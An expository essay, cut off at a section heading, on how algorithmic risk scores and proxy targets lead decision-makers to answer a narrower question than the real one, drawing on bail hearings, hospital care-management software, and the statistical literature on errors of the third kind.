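# How automated systems simplify decisions and users lose sight of the underlying question

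## The user's question and the system's question

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether the accused waits for trial at home or in jail. In many American courts, the judge now has a risk assessment from software that uses recorded facts about the defendant to estimate the likelihood of a bad outcome, usually a missed court date or a new arrest before trial. Public agencies use similar tools to choose which homes to inspect for lead and which families a child welfare worker should see. The software handles one narrow part of the decision, and an official remains responsible for the whole. Researchers in statistics, planning, management and computer science have described how easily people come to treat an answer to the narrow part as an answer to the whole. Some of them described this well before such software existed.

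A bail decision involves many considerations. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that pretrial decisions must limit the risk of missed court and rearrest while also giving priority to the defendant's liberty, and that people disagree strongly about how to balance such goals. In a hypothetical case, the police have charged a warehouse worker with two small children with theft. If he spends six weeks in jail, he will probably lose his job, someone else will have to look after his children, and his lawyer will have to prepare the defence during prison visits. If he goes home, he may miss court or steal. The software provides a single number, such as a 20 per cent chance that he will miss court.

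### Definitions

The *decision question* is what the user of a system has to decide, with all the considerations that bear on it. Here, the judge has to decide whether to release this man, and on what conditions. A *prediction* is an estimate of an unknown outcome from facts already on record. The *target variable* is the recorded outcome that developers build a system to predict, for instance an entry in the court's files showing that a past defendant failed to appear. The *score* is the prediction as the judge sees it, expressed as a percentage or a point on a scale.

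A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for what people care about. The judge cares whether the man will commit another crime. No database records that, but databases do record arrests. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, call such an outcome a "target of convenience", one with easily available data. They add that many crimes never lead to an arrest, and that the police may be selective about whom they arrest for the crimes they see. Missed court dates are a similarly weak proxy for flight, since a man may miss court because he left the state or because his bus was late.

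*Question substitution* means treating the answer to the system's narrower question as the answer to the decision question. A judge does this when they read "20 per cent", think it is high, and order detention for that reason alone.

Green and Chen draw on policy documents and court rulings to describe more exactly what should happen instead, in two stages. In the risk-prediction process, the judge forms a perception of risk from the defendant's attributes. In the decision-making process, the judge weighs that perceived risk against other factors, such as the harm of detention, and decides. Advocates of risk assessments assume that the software improves the prediction without changing the weighing. To make this assumption testable, Green and Chen treat the weighing as a function that gives the probability of detention at each level of perceived risk. If the function changes when the judge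 sees a score, the software has affected the weighing and not just the prediction.

Some crude arithmetic shows how much falls outside the prediction. Let *p* be the chance that the defendant misses court if he goes home, *H* the harm of a missed date, and *D* the harm of holding him until the trial. If nothing else counted, and if jail were the only way to secure his attendance, the judge should detain him when

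*p* × *H* > *D*.

With *p* at 0.2, detention makes sense only if a missed date is more than five times as bad as six weeks in jail. Software can estimate *p*, but *H* and *D* are value judgements that a more precise *p* will not settle. *D*, for example, is much larger for a man with a job and children than for a man with neither. The assumption about jail is also questionable. Barocas and colleagues suggest that courts might do better to help people appear, by providing transport and child care, than to predict who will fail to appear and punish them for it.

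The score can still be useful. A judge without a good estimate of *p* will guess one, and Green and Chen cite several studies in which algorithmic advice made people's predictions more accurate. Letting a computer make the prediction does not harm the decision as long as the judge then considers the rest of the question.

### Two different mistakes

Question substitution is easy to confuse with *overreliance*, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Suppose the court's database has merged the warehouse worker's file with that of another man of the same name, who has missed three hearings, and the score comes out at 60 per cent. The judge is overrelying on the system if he or she still goes by that score after defence counsel hands up the correct record.

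Now suppose that the files are in order and the 20 per cent estimate is as accurate as such an estimate can be, so that twenty of every hundred defendants like him will miss a court date. The judge considers one in five too many and orders detention. The judge has believed nothing false but has answered the wrong question, without ever asking what six weeks in jail would do to the children or whether a text message the evening before would bring the man to court.

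One way to tell the two mistakes apart is to ask whether a perfect score would have prevented them. It would have prevented only the first, because there would have been no error to accept. Even a judge who knew for certain that the man would miss his court date would have to ask whether a ride to the courthouse might make jail unnecessary. Both mistakes can happen in the same hearing, and a judge who has stopped thinking about anything except the score is perhaps less likely to notice that it is wrong.

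The distinction matters when reading the research because overreliance is easier to measure than question substitution. An experimenter can mix wrong outputs with right ones and count how often people follow the wrong ones. Green and Chen cite evidence that incorrect predictions worsen expert judgements, but also evidence that experts can override some of them. Question substitution can't be counted this way because, as they also note, many policy decisions have no straightforward correct answer. In a study that checks only whether people follow good scores and reject bad ones, a judge who jailed everyone scored above 15 per cent without further thought could appear to be an ideal user.

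### Older accounts of the wrong problem

This worry predates the software. *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing* (Wang, 2026) summarises the American philosopher John Dewey's books of 1910 and 1938 as following reflective thought from a felt difficulty to the determination of a problem. On this account, people begin with something that is going badly, and working out what the problem is is part of the inquiry. In a court system, the felt difficulty might be that the jail is full of people whom no court has convicted, or that hearings keep failing to go ahead because the defendant is not there. Someone could turn either difficulty into the problem "Predict who will miss court" or the problem "Find out why people miss court." Turning a goal or a difficulty into an answerable question is now called *problem formulation*.

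Statistics students learn early about two kinds of error in testing a hypothesis, finding an effect that does not exist and missing one that does. *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting* (Kimball, 1957) added the error of "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". (Other statisticians have used "third kind" for other errors, such as getting the direction of an effect wrong.) In one of Kimball's examples from practice, an engineer working on corrosion brought a statistician a list of nineteen particle sizes, from 25.6 down to 0.7. He said his method could not detect anything smaller, and he wanted to estimate the mean and variance of the whole distribution. The statistician was busy and handed him a reprint on normal distributions with one end cut off, which was a fair reply to the request. But the engineer had been letting particles settle in a liquid and calculating, at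 successive times, what percentage of them exceeded a given diameter. He had fixed the diameters on his list himself by choosing when to measure. His data were the percentages, which he had left off the list, and they required a different method.

The mistake came to light when one of the engineer's calculations gave a value far outside the range of a table in the reprint, and he went back to ask about it. Kimball thought that it might otherwise have gone unnoticed indefinitely, as he believed many others did. He blamed such errors on poor communication, both by researchers who think a full explanation would waste the statistician's time and by statisticians who do not try to learn what the researcher is doing. He advised consultants to prepare, be patient and keep asking questions. A judge with a printout has no consultant to ask what the number is for, and no out-of-range value to reveal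 the error, because a score that answers the wrong question looks the same as one that answers the right question.

Poor communication may also be too kind an explanation for Kimball's error. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, a later paper that discusses the error, accuses many statisticians of pursuing mathematically tractable alternatives to the questions researchers need answered. If that is right, the question shifts towards whatever the available methods can handle, much as the "target of convenience" shifts towards whatever the database holds.

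Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, extended the idea from statistical consulting to problem solving in general. They defined the error as a probability, the chance that someone has worked out a solution to a different problem from the one that needed solving. This makes it comparable to the error rates statisticians already calculate, but it is unclear whether anyone could calculate it, since that would require knowing beforehand which problem was right. Writers on management instead looked for procedures to reduce the error. *Dialectical Decision Theory* proposed a dialectical method, in which opposed views of a problem are set against each other. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* gives a reason why organisations might need such a procedure. An industrial engineer will trace a firm's trouble to the flow of work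 materials, while a different specialist will blame the structure of the organisation. By the same reasoning, data scientists hired by a court will probably define its problem as one of prediction.

Kimball's cure assumes that the researcher knows the real problem and will state it when questioned. In *The Future of Data Analysis*, Tukey (1962) was less confident of that. His best-known maxim is that an approximate answer to the right question, even if that question is vague, is "far better" than an exact answer to the wrong one. He reasoned that an analyst's knowledge of the real problem will be approximate at best, so data analysis has to progress through approximate answers. Anyone can make a wrong question precise, so precision is no sign that the question is right. Tukey accepted exact solutions to simplified problems, provided that people remembered the simplification. Calculus students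 work out which shape holds the most for the least surface, he observed, and nobody complains that milk bottles are neither spheres nor cylinders, because everyone understands the result as guidance. He objected to "sanctification", the use of formal procedures to protect a conclusion from all criticism. A judge can use a risk score either way, as guidance about one consideration or as cover for a decision the judge would rather not defend.

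An article in the magazine Significance places the maxim alongside a remark usually credited to the statistician George Box, in which the "big approximation" is getting from the problem one wants to solve to a problem that statistics can handle, and the "small approximation" is solving it. The statistician David Hand writes that he has never been entirely convinced by either saying, and that they sound to him like nice soundbites. The bail hearing gives him some support, because an approximate answer to the right question still has to be good enough to use. A judge who asks exactly the right question but has only a hunch about the risk may well jail more people and achieve less than a colleague who relies on a good score.

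A deeper disagreement is about whether there is a right question at all. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, argued that there is none in social policy, where the parties do not agree even on how to formulate the problem. They held that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, so responses to social problems cannot be meaningfully correct or false. They called such problems "wicked", a term still in use. Bail is a wicked problem because people who agree on every fact about the warehouse worker can still disagree about how much his liberty weighs against a one-in-five chance that he will miss court, and no expert can settle that disagreement for them.

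Even if no formulation of a question is the right one, question substitution is still a meaningful idea, because people can know that a question is too narrow without agreeing on a wider one. The parties to a dispute about bail differ over how much weight to give liberty, safety and the defendant's family, but hardly any of them think that only the risk of a missed court date matters. Nearly all of them could therefore agree that "will he miss court?" is too narrow. Rittel and Webber do rule out a purely technical fix, in which developers solve the problem by finding the correct target variable.

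*From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action* (Schön, 1983) comes closest to the position of the judge. Donald Schön studied how professionals work. He had based his doctoral thesis on Dewey and later described his own theory as a version of Dewey's. He complained that the usual picture of professional work includes only problem solving and leaves out *problem setting*, the process of defining the decision, the ends and the available means. For example, engineers can use standard techniques to build a road well once they know which road to build, but deciding which one to build mixes geography, money and politics. If the finished road destroys a neighbourhood, the engineers again face a situation that no one has yet defined as a problem. Someone must set the problem before technical problem solving can begin, but setting it is not a technical task, because no technique from applied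 research can resolve a conflict between ends.

Schön also described how professionals who would rather keep their technique make the situation fit it. They ignore facts outside their categories, or explain away awkward cases with a label such as "problem tenant". He thought that formal computer models had been useful in inventory control and logistics but had generally failed in less clearly defined fields, including housing policy and criminal justice. He was judging models from the decades before 1983, so his verdict is not evidence of how well a present-day risk tool predicts. The argument about problem setting does not depend on that verdict, since a tool can predict missed court dates very well without resolving the conflict between liberty and safety.

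### Where the question gets lost

In the warehouse worker's case, the wider question could disappear long before the hearing. The court system and its developers may choose missed dates as the target because the files contain them. If the files do not record why people stayed away, the system's output will not reflect reasons such as a late bus or a sick child.

The form of the output can narrow the judge's decision further. A judge shown a figure of 20 per cent must still decide whether that risk is too high. If the screen instead shows the word "high", or a recommendation to detain, somebody has already decided how much risk is too much by setting a threshold that the judge may never see.

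A judge with forty cases to hear may knowingly decide one based on the score alone. A judge may also answer the system's question instead of their own without noticing, which psychologists call attribute substitution. In both cases, information about the person's job and children may be in the file, a page or two after the score.

A court can lose sight of the underlying question even when individual judges keep it in mind. If the chief judge requires written reasons only from judges who depart from the recommendation, or if the county assesses its bail programme by how often orders match scores, following the score becomes the safe choice. A judge who releases the warehouse worker against the recommendation must then write a memorandum, and will have to answer for the decision if the worker does not return to court.

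## Choosing what the system predicts

In principle, problem formulation for a system that learns from past cases has four steps. People state a goal, choose a measurable outcome to stand for it, find data that record the outcome, and train a model on those data.

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants good sales staff. The employer would like them to be personable but does not know how to measure that, and may settle for sales figures because they are easier to monitor. The employer then needs records that link old job applications to later sales, and would have to choose another outcome if the firm recorded sales only by branch. A model learns which features of past applications went with high sales and predicts a sales figure for each new applicant. The question of whom to hire has now become a question of who will sell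 the most, so an applicant who would have sold slightly less but trained the newcomers would rank lower.

In the first phase of CRISP-DM, the most widely adopted guide to this kind of project, analysts learn what the business wants and convert it into a technical problem. Passi and Barocas observe that the guide gives very little guidance on how to do this. It does tell analysts to expect to move back and forth between phases, which is closer to what happens, since people go back and change the question when they discover that the data are missing or the model does not work.

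### A project that kept changing its question

One of the two researchers spent six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company, which they call DataVector. The fieldwork produced more than fifty interviews and four hundred pages of notes. Their main case is a subsidiary, "CarCorp", that sells car dealers the details of people who want a car loan but have poor credit or little credit history. The trade calls these people leads. CarCorp's project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

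Staff disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought it depended on a lead's salary, others on whether the dealer had the desired car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they defined quality as the likelihood that a given dealer would finance that person. Dealers approve loans in different ways, so the task was to match each lead to the right dealer. To learn this, a model needed records of whom each dealer had approved. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers shared their approvals with it because they had little to gain.

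The teams then looked at the credit data they already had, since credit scores weigh heavily in loan approvals. The law barred CarCorp from getting exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent, so it relied on approximate ranges from partner firms, which covered about a tenth of the leads. The ranges differed between partners, and one might use 476 to 525 while another used 451 to 500. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts offered a shortcut. Market analysis, and to some extent word of mouth, indicated that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of approval, so the teams redefined a good lead as someone with a score above 500.

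The model failed even on this simpler question. Many leads fell between 476 and 525, on both sides of the cutoff, and for these the model did at best slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax data by postal area did not help. The team considered buying commercial data but could not tell whether it would be useful without buying it first. Two months later the company halted the project.

Each substitution was a sensible response to an obstacle, and nobody at CarCorp ever decided that a score of 500 was what made a customer worth having. Afterwards, one of the business analysts told the researchers that the project had failed because people have bad credit for thousands of reasons, such as a divorce or a gambling problem, and most of these never appear in the data. This is a good explanation of why credit scores are hard to predict, but it has little to do with his team's original question,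 which was what dealers want from a lead. One of the people formulating the problem had lost sight of the underlying question before the system had any users.

The choice of target would also have affected people looking for loans. Almost everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer under the matching version, but under the credit-score version, people with scores below 500 might never reach one, even if dealers had lent to people like them before. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer. A matching model learns the dealers' past preferences, including their prejudices, while with a cut-off at 500, dealers might receive customers they would have overlooked. The researchers report that the staff did not explicitly debate any of this. None of the definitions covered whether the loan would be good for the borrower.

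One abandoned project is weak evidence of how companies generally choose their targets. Passi and Barocas say they saw similar dynamics in several other projects and picked this one because the work of formulating the problem was especially visible in it.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

CarCorp's model was never used. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that hospitals across the United States were already using. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so they use software to decide who should get one. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

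The software predicts a patient's total medical spending for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims. The data include age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

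Outside researchers rarely see how commercial software works, but this team had the inputs, the scores, the target variable and the patients' later health records. The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of the scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, about 26 per cent more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

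Yet the software predicted its target well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The problem was that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They also received less specialist care and had more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, such as transport, work and child care, and to Black patients' lower trust in the health system. They also cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors, in which those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the preventive care they were offered.

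Two invented patients show how a correct forecast can produce the wrong ranking. Carol has arthritis in one knee and is otherwise well. She has a car and an understanding employer, sees a specialist whenever the knee hurts, and will have it replaced in the spring. Denise has diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and heart failure. She has gone to the clinic only twice this year because each visit takes two buses and loses her a day's pay. The software predicts that Carol will cost $32,000 next year and Denise $9,000. The bills match both predictions to the dollar, so checking them would reveal no error. If the programme gives its last place to the patient with the higher predicted cost, Carol gets it. Ranking them by number of chronic conditions would put Denise first, with four to Carol's one.

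To estimate how much the error mattered, the researchers simulated replacing white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The higher figure is the share that would result if the hospital could close the gap in health completely, and no model produced it.

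They also trained three models of their own on the same patients and in the same way, changing only the target. For the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest, the table shows their share of each outcome and the proportion who were Black.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
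| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted every outcome reasonably well, including the ones they had not been trained to predict. A buyer who looked only at predictive performance might have seen little difference between them, but the proportion of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

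Doctors had the final say in many cases but corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9 per cent.

The manufacturer had some reason to choose cost as the target. The programmes exist partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might well gain most from them. The choice was also normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A hospital that used that evaluation to find the best product would have been comparing how well each one predicted cost, rather than how well it identified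 the patients who would gain most from the programmes.

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

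The new target is still a proxy. A count of chronic conditions gives a well-controlled thyroid problem the same weight as heart failure, and it can include only conditions a doctor has diagnosed. If Denise has a fifth illness that is undiagnosed because she seldom sees a doctor, the count will miss it for much the same reason the cost figure did.

### The gap between the target and what people care about

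Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduce a general notation for such cases in *Ground(less) Truth*. *Y\** is the outcome the human decision-maker cares about, which no database contains, and *Y* is the recorded outcome the model predicts in its place. For the hospital, *Y\** is medical need and *Y* is the cost of care. A lender cares about creditworthiness and has records of loan defaults. An employer cares about job performance but may have only supervisors' reviews.

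They show how these quantities relate in a causal diagram, where an arrow from one thing to another means the first affects the second. One arrow runs from *Y\** to *Y*, because illness leads to spending, though imperfectly. Others run from the decision to both. Enrolling Denise in the programme may improve her health while raising the cost of her care, because she finally sees a specialist. The proxy and what it stands for would then move in opposite directions, and a hospital that judged the programme by spending would conclude that it had failed her, even though her health had improved.

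The decision also affects what the records contain. A court learns whether a defendant will return to court only if a judge releases him, so it has no record of what jailed defendants would have done. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. A model trained only on released defendants may predict poorly for those who were jailed, especially if judges jailed some of them for reasons not recorded in the file, such as how they behaved in the courtroom.

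Recorded behaviour can be a misleading proxy even when the recording is perfect. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, point out that designers build recommender systems to predict what people will click on, hoping to find what those people prefer, although people can click mindlessly. They make a similar point about software that learns to imitate radiologists, which predicts the diagnosis a radiologist makes in the moment, while its designers hope for the one the radiologist would reach on reflection.

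Testing the model will not expose the gap if the test uses the same kind of record as the training. Passi and Barocas point out that a model trained and tested on arrest records can look accurate however badly arrests reflect crime. Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap in health care only because they had separate evidence of how ill the patients were. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments on how people work with algorithms and found that only a small fraction examined anything related to the difference between *Y* and *Y\**.

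In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) use such observations to argue against a whole class of systems. They define *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict people's futures and basing decisions about them on those predictions. Drawing on 387 reports, articles and web pages, they chose eight consequential applications and argued that seven objections apply to every one. One objection is that what the model predicts doesn't match what people care about. They illustrate this with an imaginary American state that abolishes its minimum driving age and instead gives licences to applicants who pass a driving test and have a low predicted risk of an accident. Because accidents are rare, the developers train the model on speeding violations. The model works less well than they expected, and road safety improves much less than the state had hoped.

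Wang and colleagues also explain why officials find such systems attractive. Once officials have chosen a target, the best policy appears to be whichever rule predicts it most accurately, so the decision seems apolitical. The choice of target is still political, though few people will look for politics there.

"Against Predictive Optimization" concludes that predictive optimization is illegitimate unless its developers can show otherwise. The evidence about targets alone does not support so strong a conclusion. The paper has only partial evidence for some combinations of objection and application, and the hospital case suggests that developers can sometimes fix a bad target with little effort. But a better target would not answer another of the paper's objections, which concerns how far a prediction can guide action.

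### Predicting an outcome and changing it

A third patient at the invented hospital, Walter, has six chronic conditions and lives with his daughter, a retired nurse who manages his appointments and checks his pills. He is sicker than Denise, but the programme would add little to the care he already gets. Ranking the patients by cost puts Carol first, ranking them by illness puts Walter first, and ranking them by how much the programme would help probably puts Denise first. The hospital cannot derive that last ranking from either cost or illness.

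Obermeyer and colleagues say that finding the patients who would benefit most is a problem of cause and effect. Health systems turn it into a prediction problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Predicting illness instead of cost still relies on that assumption.

The same difficulty arises in court. Suppose a defendant will miss his hearing with probability *r*₀ if the court does nothing and *r*₁ if it sends him a reminder. The reminder lowers his risk by *r*₀ − *r*₁. One man has a risk of 40 per cent because he is planning to leave the state, and a reminder brings it down to 38. Another has a risk of 20 per cent because he loses track of dates, and a reminder brings it down to 8. Reminders would prevent two missed hearings per hundred men like the first and twelve per hundred men like the second. A risk tool that estimates *r*₀ perfectly will still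 rank the first man above the second.

Some decisions need only a prediction. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Obermeyer argued in "Prediction Policy Problems" (2015) that there are many such decisions and that they matter. In their illustration, as Wang and colleagues retell it, someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't affect the weather, so a good forecast is all the person needs. The 2015 paper's main practical example is hip or knee replacement. The operation is painful at first and its benefits come over years, so a forecast that the patient will soon die of something else is a strong reason not to operate, whatever the surgeon knows about cause and effect.

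Wang and colleagues reply that few real problems resemble the umbrella example. In their review, they found none in which people could identify the best intervention without causal modelling. The surgical example illustrates the disagreement, because a surgeon can use a forecast of death to rule out surgery for some patients, but not to identify which of those who will live would walk better with a new hip and which would do as well with physiotherapy.

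Whether a decision needs only a prediction seems to depend on which actions are being considered. If a judge can only jail or release a defendant, bail is fairly close to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a forecast of rain. The judge already knows how jail affects the chance of a missed hearing, and needs to predict only what the defendant would do if released. Once the court can also offer a reminder or a ride, the judge needs to know how much each would help, and past outcomes alone can't show that. Someone who describes bail as a prediction problem is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that jail is the only remedy.

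Users can easily overlook the difference because supporters of risk scores often describe them as guides to action. *Precision justice*, an article on data in criminal justice, describes the aim as a score that helps to identify the most effective intervention for each defendant. To learn what works for whom, a court would have to try different forms of help, ideally assigned at random, and compare the results. Wang and colleagues concede that such evaluation is slow and expensive and leaves much unknown, which is one reason officials seldom do it. It also costs much more than making predictions from old files.

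### The defence that people use worse proxies

Defenders of these systems can reply that nobody observes medical need or dangerousness directly. A judge without software also relies on proxies, such as the charge, the arrest record or the defendant's manner, and nobody has written down or tested those proxies.

There is good evidence that unaided judges do badly. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses the nearly random assignment of cases to judges in New York City to estimate the average risk of misconduct among white and Black defendants. It attributes two-thirds of the difference in release rates between the groups to the disparate impact of the judges' decisions rather than to differences in risk.

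The evidence on accuracy is more mixed. *Psychological AI* reports that COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have consulted for over a million defendants, predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated an earlier experiment that had found laypeople as accurate as algorithms, and got nearly the same result under similar conditions. On three other datasets, however, the algorithms were more accurate, especially when the human participants did not get immediate feedback on their answers, which judges seldom get. On balance, this evidence favours the algorithms, but all of these comparisons assume that the recorded outcome is the right thing to predict.

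Another advantage of a written target is that people can inspect and change it, which no one can do with the judgment of several hundred judges. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault in the hospital software by inspecting its target, and the manufacturer could reduce the fault by changing that target. But a bad target causes the same mistake in every hospital that buys the product, whereas judges make different mistakes from one another. Even if some proxy is unavoidable, the choice of a particular one still has to be justified. In the case of the hospital software, the diagnoses needed for a better target were in the same insurance claims as the costs.

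In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tested the defence more directly by comparing an algorithm with real bail judges. They trained it on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, using only information that judges had at the hearing. They too relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to deal with selective labels. Strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, and the lenient ones release people whom the strict ones would have jailed, so the records show how those people behaved. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until it matched the strict judges' jailing rate, and compared the results. In one simulation, the algorithm's choices reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent with no increase in jailing, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase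 in crime. These figures assume that the algorithm makes the decision, and judges who are free to ignore a score may behave quite differently.

The prediction may also leave out some of the judge's goals, which Guerdan and colleagues call *omitted payoffs*. A judge might care especially about violent crime or racial inequity, and accept more missed hearings to reduce either. An algorithm that did better on missed hearings could then be worse by the judge's standards. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked these other goals too. In their simulations, the algorithm reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could do so while also reducing racial disparities.

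That is a strong answer for goals that appear in court records, but it doesn't cover other goals. Suppose a judge releases the warehouse worker, whose risk of missing a hearing is 20 per cent, because he has children and a job, and jails a man who has neither and whose risk is 15 per cent. By the algorithm's ranking this is a mistake, and swapping the two men would reduce missed hearings without jailing more people. But the swap has no downside only if six weeks in jail would do equal harm to both men and their families. In a later study of whether New York judges mispredict missed court dates, the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) acknowledges that researchers do not know a judge's preferences. Such considerations are unlikely to explain all of the 24.7 per cent gain, but the court's files cannot show how much they explain.

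## Turning a prediction into a category or a recommendation

Even when a court has chosen a suitable outcome to predict and its software predicts it accurately, the judge may never see the prediction. The software may estimate that a defendant has a 30 per cent chance of missing court, while the judge's screen shows "high risk" and advice to detain him. The label is easier to act on than the percentage, and the advice is easier still, but each step discards information.

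If a defendant's risk of missing court is 30 per cent, seventy of every hundred defendants like him will turn up. The estimate is also uncertain, because developers work from a limited number of past cases, and a different set might have given 24 or 36 per cent. The label "high risk" conveys neither kind of uncertainty. A judge who reads it could easily suppose that the defendant will probably miss court, even though he is more likely to appear. If "high" starts at 25 per cent, the label does not distinguish him from someone with a risk of 80 per cent. A recommendation to detain him leaves out even the threshold on which it is based.

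### Twelve questions in Kentucky

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a real system of this kind. Between March 2011 and June 2013, court employees in Kentucky scored each arrested person with twelve yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points, an earlier missed court date two, and an earlier felony conviction one. The total, between 0 and 24, reflected the risk that the person would miss court or be rearrested before trial. An officer then phoned a judge. The judge heard only whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), and set bail within a few minutes.

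A man with a pending case, a felony conviction, a misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date would have 12 points, which makes his risk "moderate". The rules add two points if the officer cannot verify his local address, and at least five people reached through his phone must confirm it. If only four of his friends pick up, he has 14 points and his risk is "high". The judge hears "high" without learning that two of the points came from unanswered calls. Before those calls, the man had the same "moderate" label as someone with only 6 points.

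Albright points out that these levels convey only relative risk. A judge could tell that a moderate-risk defendant was more likely to cause trouble than a low-risk one, but not whether "moderate" meant a 10 per cent or a 40 per cent chance.

### Deriving the threshold

For the warehouse worker, the rule was to detain when *p* times the harm of a missed date exceeded *D*, the harm of detention. Let *M* be the harm that detention would prevent if the defendant was in fact going to miss court. The rule becomes *p* × *M* > *D*, and dividing both sides by *M* gives the threshold:

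*p* > *D*/*M*.

Suppose that *p* is 0.30 and that officials in one county consider a missed court date twice as bad as detention, so *D*/*M* is 1/2. Detaining a hundred such defendants would do 100*D* of harm and prevent thirty missed dates, which would have done 60*D* of harm, so the county should release them. Officials in the next county consider a missed date five times as bad as detention, so *D*/*M* is 1/5. There, the same thirty missed dates would do 150*D* of harm, so the county should detain all hundred defendants.

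Both counties could use the same software and agree on every fact about the man. But if each labels anyone above its own threshold "high risk", only the second would give him that label. A judge who moved between them would see the same label with a different meaning, and the screen would not show which ratio the county had chosen.

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) derive the same rule for a court trying to prevent violent crime. They measure the cost of detention in units of crime prevented, which corresponds to *D*/*M*, and show that the court does the most good by detaining everyone whose risk exceeds that cost. For simplicity, they assume that all violent crimes are equally costly and that detention costs the same for every defendant. They say that relaxing both assumptions would not change the mathematics much, but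 that estimating the costs for each person is often difficult in practice.

The second assumption is serious for the warehouse worker. Suppose a missed court date does five units of harm, and six weeks in jail does one unit to a man with no job or family and two units to the warehouse worker, who has both. The thresholds for detention are then 20 per cent for the first man and 40 per cent for the warehouse worker. If both had a risk of 30 per cent, the judge should detain the first and release the warehouse worker, and no single cut-off would give both results.

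The threshold also depends on whether jail counts as a harm to someone who really would have missed court. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, write it in terms of two mistakes. Let *c*₁ be the cost of jailing someone who would have appeared, and *c*₂ the cost of releasing someone who does not. The threshold is then

*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

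If jail harms everyone who is jailed, *c*₁ is *D* and *c*₂ is *M* − *D*, because jailing a man to prevent a missed court date would have harmed him too. The formula again gives *D*/*M*. But an official who sees no harm in jailing a man who would have missed court will set *c*₂ at the full *M*, giving a threshold of *D*/(*D* + *M*). When *M* is twice *D*, the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and a man with a 40 per cent risk is jailed instead of released.

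Views about fairness can also change the threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that if a court must detain the same proportion of each racial group, the best rule generally has a different threshold for each group. In their illustration, a court might detain white defendants at a risk of 10 per cent and black defendants at 20 per cent. They also show that a single threshold prevents the most crime and holds everyone to the same standard, which is another idea of fairness. A court has to choose between these rules, and users cannot tell from the label which one it chose.

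Some considerations do not fit into any threshold of this kind. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that the usual ways of evaluating predictions treat each decision as separate from the others. In their example, refusing a loan to one family member may leave another less able to repay their own.

### What advice changed in Kentucky

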